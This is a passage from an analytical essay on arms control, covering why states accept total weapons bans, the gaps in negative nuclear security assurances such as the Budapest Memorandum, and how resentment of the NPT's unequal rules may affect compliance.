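Here $k$ is the cost of a secret attempt to arm, $\lambda$ is the chance that it succeeds, and $\tau_c$ is the chance that the other side detects it without inspectors. $S$ is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and $\delta$ is the weight they give to the future. $W_n$ is what the cheating state could get from a conflict once it was armed, and $V_p$ is what it would get if the deal simply collapsed. The left side is the reward a cheat risks losing, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

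$W_n$ depends on the weapon's military usefulness. If the weapon adds little to the state's strength, $W_n is not much higher than $V_p$, so the temptation to cheat is small. The deal can then survive poor detection, as long as it still saves both sides something. A few hidden warheads in a disarmed world might make a state far more powerful, so a nuclear ban would need much better detection and might fail even then.

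In 1974, American agencies disagreed about whether to seek a ban on producing chemical weapons or only a limit on stocks. Officials assumed that nobody could reliably verify chemical limits inside the Soviet Union. The arms control agency thought the United States could do without the weapons in the long run, and it accepted a greater risk of being cheated by seeking a production ban. The Joint Chiefs thought the United States needed better chemical weapons and preferred to limit stocks to agreed levels.

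Inspection still mattered separately for the chemical ban, since most Western governments would not agree to one without it.

### Nuclear weapons as a substitute

Perhaps the strongest powers could give up biological and chemical weapons only because they had nuclear weapons. The 1969 review supports this for the United States. Its staff thought biological weapons redundant in a nuclear war, and the opponents of chemical weapons relied on nuclear deterrence. One option in 1974 was to keep no ready chemical stockpile and depend entirely on conventional and nuclear forces, with better protective equipment. If that reasoning is right, the chemical and biological bans, which apply equally to all members, depend partly on the NPT's unequal rule, which lets a few states keep nuclear weapons.

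This explanation does not fit other countries well. Most parties to the BWC and the CWC have no nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan have American protection, but Brazil does not, and it joined both bans. Israel and North Korea are nuclear-armed but have stayed outside the chemical ban. The Soviet Union fits even less well, since it had thousands of nuclear warheads and still built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

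Egypt may be the best example of substitution in the other direction. It has long linked its refusal to join the CWC to Israel's nuclear arsenal. A chemical stockpile could partly offset a neighbour's nuclear weapons, though Egypt does not admit to having chemical weapons.

Strong states also gain something when a ban takes a cheap weapon away from weak ones. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. In 1969 National Security Council staff noted that biological weapons were relatively inexpensive and that virtually any industrial country could make them. The United States rated these weapons poorly, and in giving them up it could hope that other countries would give up weapons that might threaten American cities. Nuclear weapons offer no comparable trade, because a total ban would require the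 United States and Russia to give up weapons they value highly.

### The Soviet biological programme

Staff wrote in the 1969 review that no nation was known to regard biological warfare as important to its security, though they admitted that intelligence was very limited. Later Soviet actions undercut this assessment. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and became one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official records. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to expand its secret weapons work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

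In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The BWC's other parties had no inspectors to send, so they learned of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Soviet leaders evidently saw more value in these weapons than American officials did. Some of those involved also believed that the United States had only pretended to stop, and a large organisation had its own reasons to keep growing. Nobody has shown that the weapons would have helped the Soviet Union in a war, but governments act on how useful they believe a weapon is, even when outside experts rate it lower.

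Governments could therefore sign the BWC even if they still found biological weapons useful. A government that expects no inspections can sign a ban and keep its weapons. The utility argument explains which governments obey a ban better than it explains which ones join, unless joining brings inspectors who would make cheating difficult.

### Syria and Ukraine

Syria joined the CWC in autumn 2013 because the United States was threatening air strikes and Russia offered a way to avoid them. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The weapons may still have been useful to Syria. It had built them largely to deter Israel, and its forces had used gas against areas held by rebels who had little protection and could not retaliate with gas.

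Syria then broke the treaty. International investigators attributed several later attacks to government forces, including one in April 2017 that killed around 90 people in Khan Shaykhun. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. Price's optimism of 2013 looks premature, at least as a prediction about a government fighting for survival. The taboo helped create the pressure that made Syria join, but it did not stop the attacks. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors promised to help the OPCW find the remaining chemical weapons.

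The reports from Ukraine concern weaker agents. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and of using riot-control gas as a weapon. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that such use had become widespread, mainly to force Ukrainian soldiers out of shelter. The OPCW has found riot-control gas in samples from the front but did not say in its technical reports who had used it. Russia denies the charges and accuses Ukraine in turn.

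If the reports are correct, the reasoning is the same as in Vietnam, where, according to the American review of 1969, tear gas combined with other weapons made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties. The CWC bans riot-control gas as a method of warfare partly because of such uses. Chemical weapons can thus still be modestly useful in battle, even between large modern armies. By the Western account, they are useful enough for Russia to cheat on the convention, though this seems too small a benefit for Russia to leave it openly.

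### Leaving the landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines for all its parties, and more than 160 states had joined by 2025. Many armies considered the mines useful when they gave them up. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, so the ban, though total for its parties, did not bind the strongest military powers.

Finland did not join the Mine Ban Treaty until 2012, because its plans for defending its long border with Russia relied on mines. It then destroyed about a million of them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland and four other countries on NATO's eastern side decided to withdraw. The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. All five governments cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined the treaty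 and so had remained free to use mines.

These governments had come to think an invasion more likely, and so expected to need mines more. That explains the timing better than stigma or inspection does, since campaigners still condemned mines for maiming civilians and the verification rules had not changed. A weapon's military utility can rise again after a state has signed a ban.

Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the convention, and its government argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines. Moral commitment seems to explain part of the difference between the two neighbours.

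The five states that left were also bound by a rule that their likely enemy had never accepted. Russia is a party to the chemical and biological bans, and none of the five has proposed leaving those. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Russia has allegedly breached its obligations in Ukraine and because chemical weapons would do less than mines to slow an invading army. It is hard to tell how much the five were influenced by the value of mines and how much by Russia's freedom to use them.

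### A version that could be wrong

The utility argument is circular if the only evidence that a weapon had low utility is that states gave it up. And if "cost" covers every reason a government might have for giving up a weapon, no decision could count against the argument. One could explain even Syria's decision to give up gas in 2013 by counting the threat of American bombing as a cost of keeping it.

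A testable version of this claim would count only military uses and treat political drawbacks separately. It would rely on evidence from before a government accepts the ban, such as staff assessments, war plans and spending on replacements. It would then predict that governments refuse, leave or secretly break total bans on weapons that their own planners rate highly. The American decisions of 1969 fit this prediction well, and so does the refusal of every nuclear-armed state to accept a nuclear ban while it modernises its arsenal. Finland fits only in part, since it obeyed the landmine ban for more than a decade despite its planners' doubts.

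A weapon's low military value is clearly not enough to produce a ban. American officials already doubted the value of chemical weapons in 1969, but the CWC took another 24 years and required Soviet consent to inspections and an American concession on the reserve. States also sign bans on weapons they still value, as the Soviet Union and Syria did. Low value does look close to necessary for a narrower and more important outcome, a total ban that the strongest military powers both join and obey. The evidence is too limited to call this a law, since there are only two such treaties and the Soviet Union cheated on one of them for years.

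The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a partial exception. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, although both thought the missiles useful. But they could still reach most of the same targets with aircraft, submarines and longer-range missiles, so both kept their nuclear deterrents.

Better conventional weapons might replace nuclear weapons for some American purposes, but they would probably make nuclear weapons more valuable to North Korea, Russia and other states that feared those conventional forces. In 1969 the United States could decide that it did not need biological weapons, even if other countries kept theirs. Nuclear-armed states could accept a nuclear ban on the same grounds only if nuclear weapons lost their value to the weaker side in a rivalry as well as to the stronger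 one.

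## Promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them

The NPT does not bar states with nuclear weapons from using them against its other members. The negotiators of 1968 left that problem to the UN Security Council, and governments have since dealt with it mainly through declarations that they can revise on their own. The agenda of the 2026 review conference, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), still included "effective international arrangements" against nuclear attack.

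### Four promises that sound alike

A negative security assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them, against states that have none. A positive security assurance is a promise to help a state if it is attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, though the help may be limited to a Security Council debate and medical supplies.

A state that pledges no first use promises not to use nuclear weapons unless someone has used them first. This protects nuclear-armed rivals too. The pledge almost includes a negative assurance, because a country without nuclear weapons cannot use them first. But if that country's nuclear-armed ally used them first, the pledge would allow a nuclear reply against both.

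Alliance guarantees go much further. NATO members promise to treat an attack on one, even a conventional attack, as an attack on all, and the United States may use nuclear weapons to defend them. Germany and Japan benefit from negative assurances because they have no nuclear weapons, but they also rely on an American nuclear threat that a very broad assurance would weaken. This is one reason the non-nuclear-weapon states have never fully agreed on what to ask for.

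### From Resolution 255 to the declarations of 1995

On 19 June 1968, a week after the General Assembly endorsed the NPT, the Security Council adopted Resolution 255 by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining. The Council recognised that it would have to act immediately in response to nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear-weapon state. It also welcomed statements by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they intended to provide or support assistance to any non-nuclear NPT party that suffered such aggression.

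This positive assurance added little, because the Council already had the power to act and each of the three could veto action against itself. India wanted protection from China but got only a statement of what the three intended to do in the Council. The government in Taiwan then held China's seat, but Beijing took it over in 1971 and gained a veto as well.

China pledged no first use on the day of its first test in 1964 and later promised never to use nuclear weapons against states without them. The other four nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT made their first general offers at a UN special session on disarmament in 1978. The United States and Britain promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT, unless such a state attacked them or their allies while allied to a nuclear-weapon state or acting with one. The Soviet Union promised not to use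 them against states that renounced nuclear weapons and had none on their territory. France offered only to negotiate assurances with groups of states that had formed nuclear-weapon-free zones.

The exceptions to these promises reflected the division between the two alliances in Europe. The American promise did not cover Poland if it joined a Soviet attack, and the Soviet promise did not cover West Germany, because the United States kept warheads there.

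MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* lists the lack of such assurances among the disputes that prevented a final declaration at the 1990 review conference. By 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states needed votes to extend the NPT. In early April of that year, Britain, France, Russia and the United States issued nearly identical declarations. They promised not to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear-weapon party, except in response to an invasion or other attack that the party carried out or sustained in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. Britain added that its promise did not cover a state in material breach of its non-proliferation obligations. China repeated its unconditional promise.

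On 11 April, a month before the extension, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 984, which took note of the declarations "with appreciation". Under the resolution, if a state suffered a nuclear attack, the permanent members would bring the matter to the Council at once, other states might send medical or technical help, and the aggressor might owe compensation. The extension package added that further steps "could take the form of an internationally legally binding instrument". No such instrument followed, and once the treaty had been extended, the five no longer had their main reason to act quickly.

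### The protocols to nuclear-weapon-free zones

The five nuclear-weapon states have made legally binding promises to some states. Countries in Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia have set up nuclear-weapon-free zones by treaty. Each treaty has a protocol that legally binds the nuclear-weapon states that ratify it not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members.

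All five nuclear-weapon states have ratified the Latin American protocol, and all except the United States have ratified the South Pacific, African and Central Asian ones. None had signed the Southeast Asian protocol by 2025, although China had said it was ready to. That protocol would also forbid the use of nuclear weapons within the zone, which includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones. The nuclear-weapon states object that this could restrict their ships and submarines in disputed waters.

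Ratification does not always remove the exceptions, because several of the five nuclear-weapon states attached statements that restored them. When Britain joined the African protocol, for example, it kept its exceptions for attacks in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state and for material breach. When the United States signed that protocol in April 1996, a White House official said it would not limit American options if a member attacked with weapons of mass destruction. The US government was worried at the time about a suspected chemical weapons plant in Libya.

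Nuclear-weapon-free zones are still the best legal protection a state without a nuclear ally can have. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) describes them as one of the most underappreciated tools in non-proliferation and disarmament. But a zone requires neighbouring states to agree, and South Korea, Ukraine and Iran, which have more reason than most to fear a nuclear-armed state, do not belong to one.

### What each of the five promises now

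China's wording is the simplest. Its 2019 defence white paper, excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), "unconditionally" rules out both nuclear attacks and nuclear threats against countries that have no such weapons, and against nuclear-weapon-free zones. The other four NPT nuclear-weapon states all qualify their promises.

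It is slightly unclear which document states current American policy. The Biden administration published the last full nuclear posture review in 2022. The Trump administration has suggested that it will not conduct a new one, so the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces parts of the 2018 review from Trump's first term. Both reviews contain the same basic assurance, which dates from 2010, but in the 2018 text the United States reserves a wider right to change it.

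| State | Assurance | Exceptions and reservations | Related changes in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No use or threat of use against any non-nuclear-weapon state or zone; no first use against anyone | None | A new arms control white paper in 2025 kept the policy |
| France | No use against NPT non-nuclear-weapon states that respect their obligations on weapons of mass destruction (2015 wording) | States that breach those obligations; France also reserves its right of self-defence | A presidential speech in March 2026 announced a larger arsenal and possible deployments elsewhere in Europe |
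| Russia | No use against NPT non-nuclear-weapon states (1995 declaration) | An attack in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state | None; a 2024 doctrine had already lowered the stated threshold for nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | No use or threat of use against NPT non-nuclear-weapon states (2021 wording) | States in material breach; Britain may review the promise if chemical, biological or comparable new threats require it | The 2025 defence review opened the door to more ways of delivering nuclear weapons |
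| United States | No use or threat of use against NPT non-nuclear-weapon states that comply with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations | States not in compliance; the 2018 review reserves a right to adjust the promise because of non-nuclear strategic attacks | No new posture review expected |

The James Martin Center's guide to these documents mentions no change to the assurances in 2025 or early 2026. Related policies did change, and Russia's covers some of the same cases as its assurance. Its 2024 doctrine treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state participates in or supports it. Russia's 1995 declaration already made an exception for attacks "in association" with a nuclear-weapon state, but the newer text suggests a broad reading, in which supplying weapons or intelligence might be enough to trigger the exception.

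### What the exceptions do

The exception for allies has a clear military logic. In 1978 American planners did not want to promise not to use nuclear weapons against East German divisions advancing alongside Soviet ones. But the state making the promise also decides what counts as association. A non-nuclear-weapon state that fears a nuclear-armed neighbour will naturally look for a nuclear-armed ally, and may then lose the protection of the neighbour's promise.

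The exception for violators gives states a reason to obey the NPT, and it would be odd to reward a government for a promise it is breaking. When the United States adopted its current wording in 2010, officials said the assurance excluded Iran and North Korea. But no court or treaty body has to confirm a breach before the assurance lapses, and a suspected violator is also the state most likely to be considering whether it needs nuclear weapons.

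Chemical and biological weapons are the hardest case for these promises. In January 1991 George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of the "strongest possible response" if Iraq used them. Iraq was a non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT, and it had not attacked in alliance with any nuclear-weapon state. James Baker, his secretary of state, later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the response might be nuclear, although Bush had decided that it would not be. No one can establish whether this hint was why Iraq didn't use its chemical weapons, because the conventional threat was overwhelming too.

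Supporters of keeping such a threat can point out that the United States has since given up chemical retaliation. Critics answer that a nuclear response to a gas attack would be wildly disproportionate, and that conventional forces can punish such an attack. Nuclear threats against chemical programmes also mostly affect states that negative assurances are supposed to protect. *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Gartzke and Kroenig, 2014) summarises a study by Horowitz and Narang, who found that states seeking nuclear weapons were more likely to pursue chemical and biological weapons too, while states that already had nuclear weapons were less likely to.

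### Whether anyone should believe an assurance

The legal force of the 1995 declarations is uncertain. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A non-nuclear-weapon state could argue that the 1995 declarations bind the governments that made them in the same way, especially since those governments were asking for votes on the NPT at the time. The United States has generally treated its assurance as a political commitment. Resolution 984 does little to settle the question, because the Security Council only took note of the declarations.

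A promise of restraint is also hard to verify, because inspectors who can count warheads still cannot check what a president would do in a crisis. The Soviet Union pledged no first use in 1982, and Warsaw Pact documents that came to light after the Cold War showed plans and exercises with early nuclear strikes. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. Actual use would be easy to detect, but only after the promise had failed to protect the victim. Threats are easier to detect than intentions but harder to identify than use, since leaders can hint at nuclear weapons without naming a target.

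A government that used a nuclear weapon against a country without one would face worldwide condemnation, probably the loss of allies, and a rush by other states to arm. It would face most of these consequences even if it had never promised not to. No state used nuclear weapons in war between 1945 and 1978, when few such promises existed, so the absence of nuclear attacks since then is weak evidence that the promises work. They probably help mostly in small ways, by making nuclear threats more embarrassing and giving officials who oppose them something to cite.

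### A worked example

Suppose a state without nuclear weapons expects to lose 2 from nuclear coercion if nothing restrains its rivals. Building a bomb would cost it 1.5, including sanctions and isolation, and would remove that loss. The numbers are invented and the unit does not matter. The state has an assurance that its rivals will honour with probability $q$. If it renounces the bomb, its expected loss is $2(1-q)$, so renouncing pays if

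$$2(1-q) < 1.5, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > 0.25.$$

Nuclear weapons are expensive, so a weak promise can persuade a state not to build them. The promise would be enough even if the state expected its rivals to break it nearly three times out of four.

Now add an expected loss of 1 from conventional attack, which the bomb would also deter. The assurance does not cover conventional attack, so that loss remains however honest the rivals are. Renouncing pays only if

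$$2(1-q) + 1 < 1.5, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > 0.75.$$

The promise is the same as before, and so is the burden of acquiring the bomb, but the state now needs far more confidence in its rivals. If the expected conventional loss reached 1.5, $q$ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, so no assurance about nuclear weapons could make renunciation the better choice.

Exceptions have a similar effect. Suppose they cover a fraction $e$ of the nuclear threats the state fears. The assurance then removes only $q(1-e)$ of the nuclear loss, and in the case with conventional attack this product must exceed 0.75. If the exceptions cover more than a quarter of the threats, even a perfectly reliable promise ($q=1$) is not enough. A government that wants a more persuasive assurance might therefore do better to remove an exception than to repeat the promise more solemnly.

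The example leaves a lot out. Building a bomb takes years, and in that time a state may be more exposed to attack than if it had never started. Many governments also see no serious nuclear threat, so for them the first loss is close to zero and the assurance hardly matters.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, along with many shorter-range ones. Ukraine physically held the weapons, but Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the strategic missiles. On 5 December 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum with it. Belarus and Kazakhstan received matching documents. Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia by mid-1996.

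The three powers made several different promises in the memorandum:

- to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
- to refrain from the threat or use of force against its territory or political independence;
- to refrain from economic coercion;
- to seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine became the victim of nuclear aggression, or of a threat of it;
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, with the usual exception for attacks in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state;
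- to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

None of them promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because they associated "guarantees" with an alliance's military commitments. The memorandum provides for no inspectors, penalties or court. In 2013, when Belarus complained that sanctions breached its own memorandum, the American embassy in Minsk replied that the document was not legally binding.

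Russia broke the promises about borders and force when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again with the full-scale invasion of 2022. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has argued that Russia's only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the memorandum's text plainly contradicts him. The United States and Britain did not break the memorandum by staying out of the war, since they had never promised to fight. They have given Ukraine far more help than the memorandum required.

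Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, so the negative assurance has held in the narrow sense. But Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert three days into the invasion, and fear of nuclear escalation is one reason Western governments have not sent troops to fight. Russia has thus gained some advantage from its arsenal over a state without one, and no assurance covers that kind of pressure. The exception for attacks made in association with a nuclear-weapon state has also become easier to invoke. Since September 2022 Russia has claimed four more Ukrainian regions as its own territory, so it could describe a Ukrainian attempt to liberate them with Western weapons as such an attack.

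In the terms of the worked example, Ukraine suffered the conventional loss. The memorandum covered that loss on paper, but the promise covering it was much less reliable than the nuclear one. This does not prove that Ukraine should have kept the warheads. Gaining control of them and maintaining them would have been expensive, and Ukraine would have risked isolation just as it needed Western money and Russian gas. Other governments can still reasonably conclude that a signed promise of restraint from a stronger neighbour is worth little unless somebody is committed to enforcing it.

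### The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan, all under IAEA safeguards. According to the United Nations, Iran's delegate complained at the 2026 review conference, after the wider campaign had begun, that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country.

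Neither Israel nor the United States broke a negative security assurance by attacking Iran. Israel is outside the NPT and has never given one. The American assurance covers only nuclear weapons, and the strikes were conventional. Iran may not have qualified for the American assurance even against nuclear attack, because the IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations on 12 June, the day before the first strikes.

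Other rules covered the attacks more directly. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with Security Council approval. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. *The NPT System Hangs in the Balance* (Kimball, 2026), by the head of the Arms Control Association, calls the attacks illegal. IAEA members resolved in 1990 that an attack on a safeguarded facility would require the Council to act immediately, almost the same formula as in Resolution 255. The IAEA resolution is not binding, and the United States can veto any Council action against itself. The Council did adopt a resolution in March 2026, but it condemned Iran's attacks on Gulf Arab states.

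The NPT does not cover attacks on safeguarded plants, but governments can promise not to make them. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of sites every January since 1992, even in years when they were close to war. Iran has no comparable agreement with the United States or Israel.

The worked example suggests that the bombing did not necessarily give other states more reason to build a bomb, because it raised both the conventional loss that a state without the bomb might expect and the cost of trying to build one. If the conventional loss rises from 1 to 2 and the cost of the bomb from 1.5 to 2.5, renouncing still requires $q$ above 0.75, as before. Countries such as Brazil, which have no enemy threatening their plants, have little reason to change either number. The bombing may have the worst effect on states already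 close to a bomb, since they can fear attack whether they stop or continue.

The attacks also hurt inspection. Kimball argues that they sabotaged negotiations meant to bring inspectors back. A government that declares its plants to the IAEA reveals their locations to the world, and it accepts this exposure because it believes openness makes an attack less likely.

### What the statistics cover

The best-known statistical work on guarantees concerns alliances. Bleek and Lorber examined whether states protected by a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Some earlier studies had found that a defence pact with a nuclear power reduced proliferation, while others had found no effect. Gartzke and Kroenig report that Bleek and Lorber, using better data and after tracing why the earlier studies disagreed, found a robust negative relationship between protection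 and all three stages of proliferation.

A correlation of this kind does not show whether allies lose interest in the bomb because they feel safe or hold back because they fear losing their protector. In the 1970s South Korea had a secret weapons programme, and the United States got it to cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant partly by calling the alliance into question. A guarantee therefore also gives the protector leverage, while a negative assurance gives almost none. Stationing weapons abroad may not be the important part of a guarantee, since Fuhrmann and Sechser found in the same collection that the pattern of foreign deployments did not fit a policy of preventing proliferation.

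These results do not transfer directly to negative assurances, because an alliance covers conventional attack and usually comes with bases, troops and joint planning, none of which an assurance provides. A statistical test of assurances would also be difficult. The five nuclear-weapon states gave nearly the same promise to all non-nuclear-weapon parties at the same time, which leaves almost no comparison group. Members of nuclear-weapon-free zones have stronger promises, but most are in regions where few states wanted a bomb.

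### The case for and against a binding treaty

Non-aligned states have sought a treaty on negative assurances for decades, and the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating body in Geneva, has had the subject on its agenda since 1979. Their argument from fairness is strong, because they gave up nuclear weapons by treaty and accept inspection, while the five nuclear-weapon states offer only declarations they can rewrite in a posture review. The five would also seem to give up little, since they say they have no intention of attacking such states with nuclear weapons. A treaty could replace several sets of exceptions with one, and it would be harder for a government to abandon once its parliament had approved it.

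The European Leadership Network (2026) recommends codifying the assurances to help reduce the divide between states that rely on nuclear deterrence and states that reject it. Kimball wants the NPT's members to begin negotiating binding assurances, but only for non-nuclear-weapon states "in good standing". That phrase would keep an exception for violators, so someone would have to decide which states are violators.

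Opponents of a treaty have usually replied that zone protocols already offer binding assurances to states that want them. This is less convincing because the United States has ratified only one of the protocols. Their military objection is stronger. A treaty without exceptions would rule out a nuclear response to a devastating biological attack, and it might worry allies who count on American nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. If the treaty kept exceptions for these cases, it would add little to the existing declarations.

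A treaty among the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT would also not bind Israel, India, Pakistan or North Korea, even though Iran worries about Israel and South Korea worries about North Korea. Inviting these four states to join as nuclear powers would give them some of the recognition that the NPT denies them.

A binding treaty still seems worth having for states that fear nuclear threats and little else, particularly if it narrowed the exceptions. It would do much less for a state in Ukraine's position. The zone protocols suggest that the five nuclear-weapon states would try to restore the exceptions through statements at ratification. The negotiators would therefore need to forbid reservations, and several states might then refuse to sign.

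The drafts at the 2026 conference went through this argument in miniature. The details of how they lost their stronger wording on binding assurances come from an unofficial comparison of the texts, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, which is user-made and unverified, so its exact wording needs caution. (It does match a sentence about Iran that the Arms Control Association quoted separately from the first draft.)

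According to that comparison, the first draft recognised a "legitimate right" of all non-nuclear-weapon parties to binding assurances from all five nuclear-weapon states. The assurances were to be unconditional and apply "under all circumstances", a standard that only China's existing policy meets. A week later, the second draft changed the "legitimate right" to a "legitimate interest". According to a companion comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, the third draft, of 17 May, still referred to "unequivocal and legally binding" assurances but no longer called them unconditional or mentioned all circumstances. The four nuclear-weapon states other than China could have accepted that wording and kept their exceptions.

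The same draft dropped a request that the Conference on Disarmament set up a body to work on the subject. It called instead for early recommendations, without specifying who should write them. It also removed a reference in the preamble to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which mattered more to Iran than anything in the paragraphs on nuclear assurances. It made the call to ratify the zone protocols slightly firmer by adding "without delay". None of these changes took effect, because the review conference adopted no substantive document. The 1995 declarations remain the last assurances that the five nuclear-weapon states coordinated.

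## How resentment of unequal rules could weaken a treaty

States without nuclear weapons complained about the NPT before it was finished, yet nearly all of them joined it and stayed. Complaints harm a treaty only if they change what governments do. Anyone who argues that resentment has weakened the NPT therefore has to show how complaints changed governments' behaviour and rule out other causes.

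### Three complaints that often run together

A discrimination grievance is a state's complaint that a treaty gives it weaker rights or heavier duties than others without good reason or adequate compensation. Different treatment alone does not justify the complaint. The CWC, for example, gave possessor states extra duties because they had weapons to destroy.

Tannenwald defines justice as an equitable distribution of benefits and burdens, and fairness as a lack of bias, so that similar cases are treated alike. A treaty can meet one standard and fail the other. Unequal rules might be applied strictly to everyone they cover, or equal rules might not be enforced against a powerful state's friends.

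| Complaint | Example under the NPT | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are unequal | Japan must open its civil nuclear plants to inspectors; the United States need not | The same rules for all, or a good reason for the difference |
| The promised return has not arrived | The five nuclear-weapon states promised disarmament talks and are not holding any | Keeping the promise |
| States apply the rules selectively | Exporting states waived their usual conditions for civil nuclear trade for India, which has the bomb, but not for Pakistan | The same response to the same conduct |

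Complaints about unequal rules arise only under a two-tier treaty. Parties to the chemical and biological bans, which set the same rules for all parties, still complain about undelivered technology and selective export controls. Resolving one complaint may also leave the others unresolved. If the United States ratified the test ban treaty, it would keep part of an old promise, but NPT inspections would remain just as unequal.

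In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting states, exempted India from its usual conditions for civil nuclear trade. Tannenwald argues that such exceptions make staying outside the NPT look beneficial. American allies can also object to unequal treatment. South Korean leaders thought it unfair that Washington let Japan, but not South Korea, enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel.

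Tannenwald argues that the failure to deliver disarmament matters most because disarmament was supposed to justify the unequal rules. States could accept those rules as a stage on the way to a disarmed world, but they now see the NPT as a way to manage the existing order for the benefit of the five nuclear-weapon states. She accepts that the inequality may last a long time, as long as it eventually ends. On her account, states can come to resent a rule they once accepted even if its wording hasn't changed.

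In *Real-World Nuclear Decision Making*, Knopf, Harrington and Pomper (2016) summarise a paper by the German political scientist Harald Müller. In his view, grievances can concern distribution, procedure or recognition, meaning whether a state has equal standing. Cheap reactors will not satisfy a government that objects to its lower status. But Müller also thinks progress on one kind of grievance can ease another. Changes in how review conferences worked made non-nuclear-weapon states feel more that their views counted, and in some years this helped the parties agree on disarmament steps.

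### The argument in four premises

The claim that resentment weakens a treaty depends on four premises:

1. Governments notice that the treaty treats them worse than others.
2. They count this as a cost or a wrong, apart from any material loss.
3. It changes what they do, and not only what they say.
4. The change makes the treaty work less well.

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise for the NPT. Some of the best evidence for the second comes from the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but *Justice and the Nonproliferation Regime* (2019) notes that people reject very unequal splits.

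The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt built a model of such behaviour. In a simplified version, which leaves out any discomfort at being ahead, player $i$ values an outcome at

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha\,\max(x_j - x_i,\,0).$$

Here $x_i$ is what the player gets, $x_j$ is what the other player gets, and $\alpha$ measures how much the player dislikes being behind. Suppose the sum is 100 dollars and $\alpha$ is 0.5. An offer of 20 leaves the other player with 80, so its value is $20 - 0.5 \times 60 = -10$, which is worse than rejecting it and getting nothing. The lowest acceptable offer is 25. If $\alpha$ were zero, the player would accept a single dollar.

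UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All* reports that when David Victor and his colleagues had experienced policymakers play these games, the policymakers were significantly less likely than college students to accept low offers. This supports the second premise, because it suggests that diplomats are not more hard-headed than the students who usually play. But an official playing for a small prize is in a very different position from a cabinet deciding on national security, and the policymakers may have rejected low offers out of a bargaining habit. Knopf and colleagues also warn against treating a state as if it were one person, and add that people often understand fairness in self-serving ways.

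The third premise is harder to establish. Tannenwald says there is strong evidence that non-nuclear-weapon states refuse new duties because they find them unfair rather than ineffective. She quotes a Brazilian delegate who urged the NPT's members to avoid measures that would widen the imbalance between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. Such statements show that states use the argument, but they are weaker evidence of motive, because a delegate who wanted to avoid inspections for commercial reasons could have made the same speech.

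The fourth premise can fail even when the other three hold. A state that blocks an empty conference document out of resentment does little damage. Some new duties have also taken effect despite resentment. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences points out that many NPT members have adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. It also mentions Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires all states to control exports and secure dangerous materials. The protocol is better evidence of consent, since states choose whether to accept it, while the Council imposed the resolution on everyone.

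### Knopf's five kinds of causes

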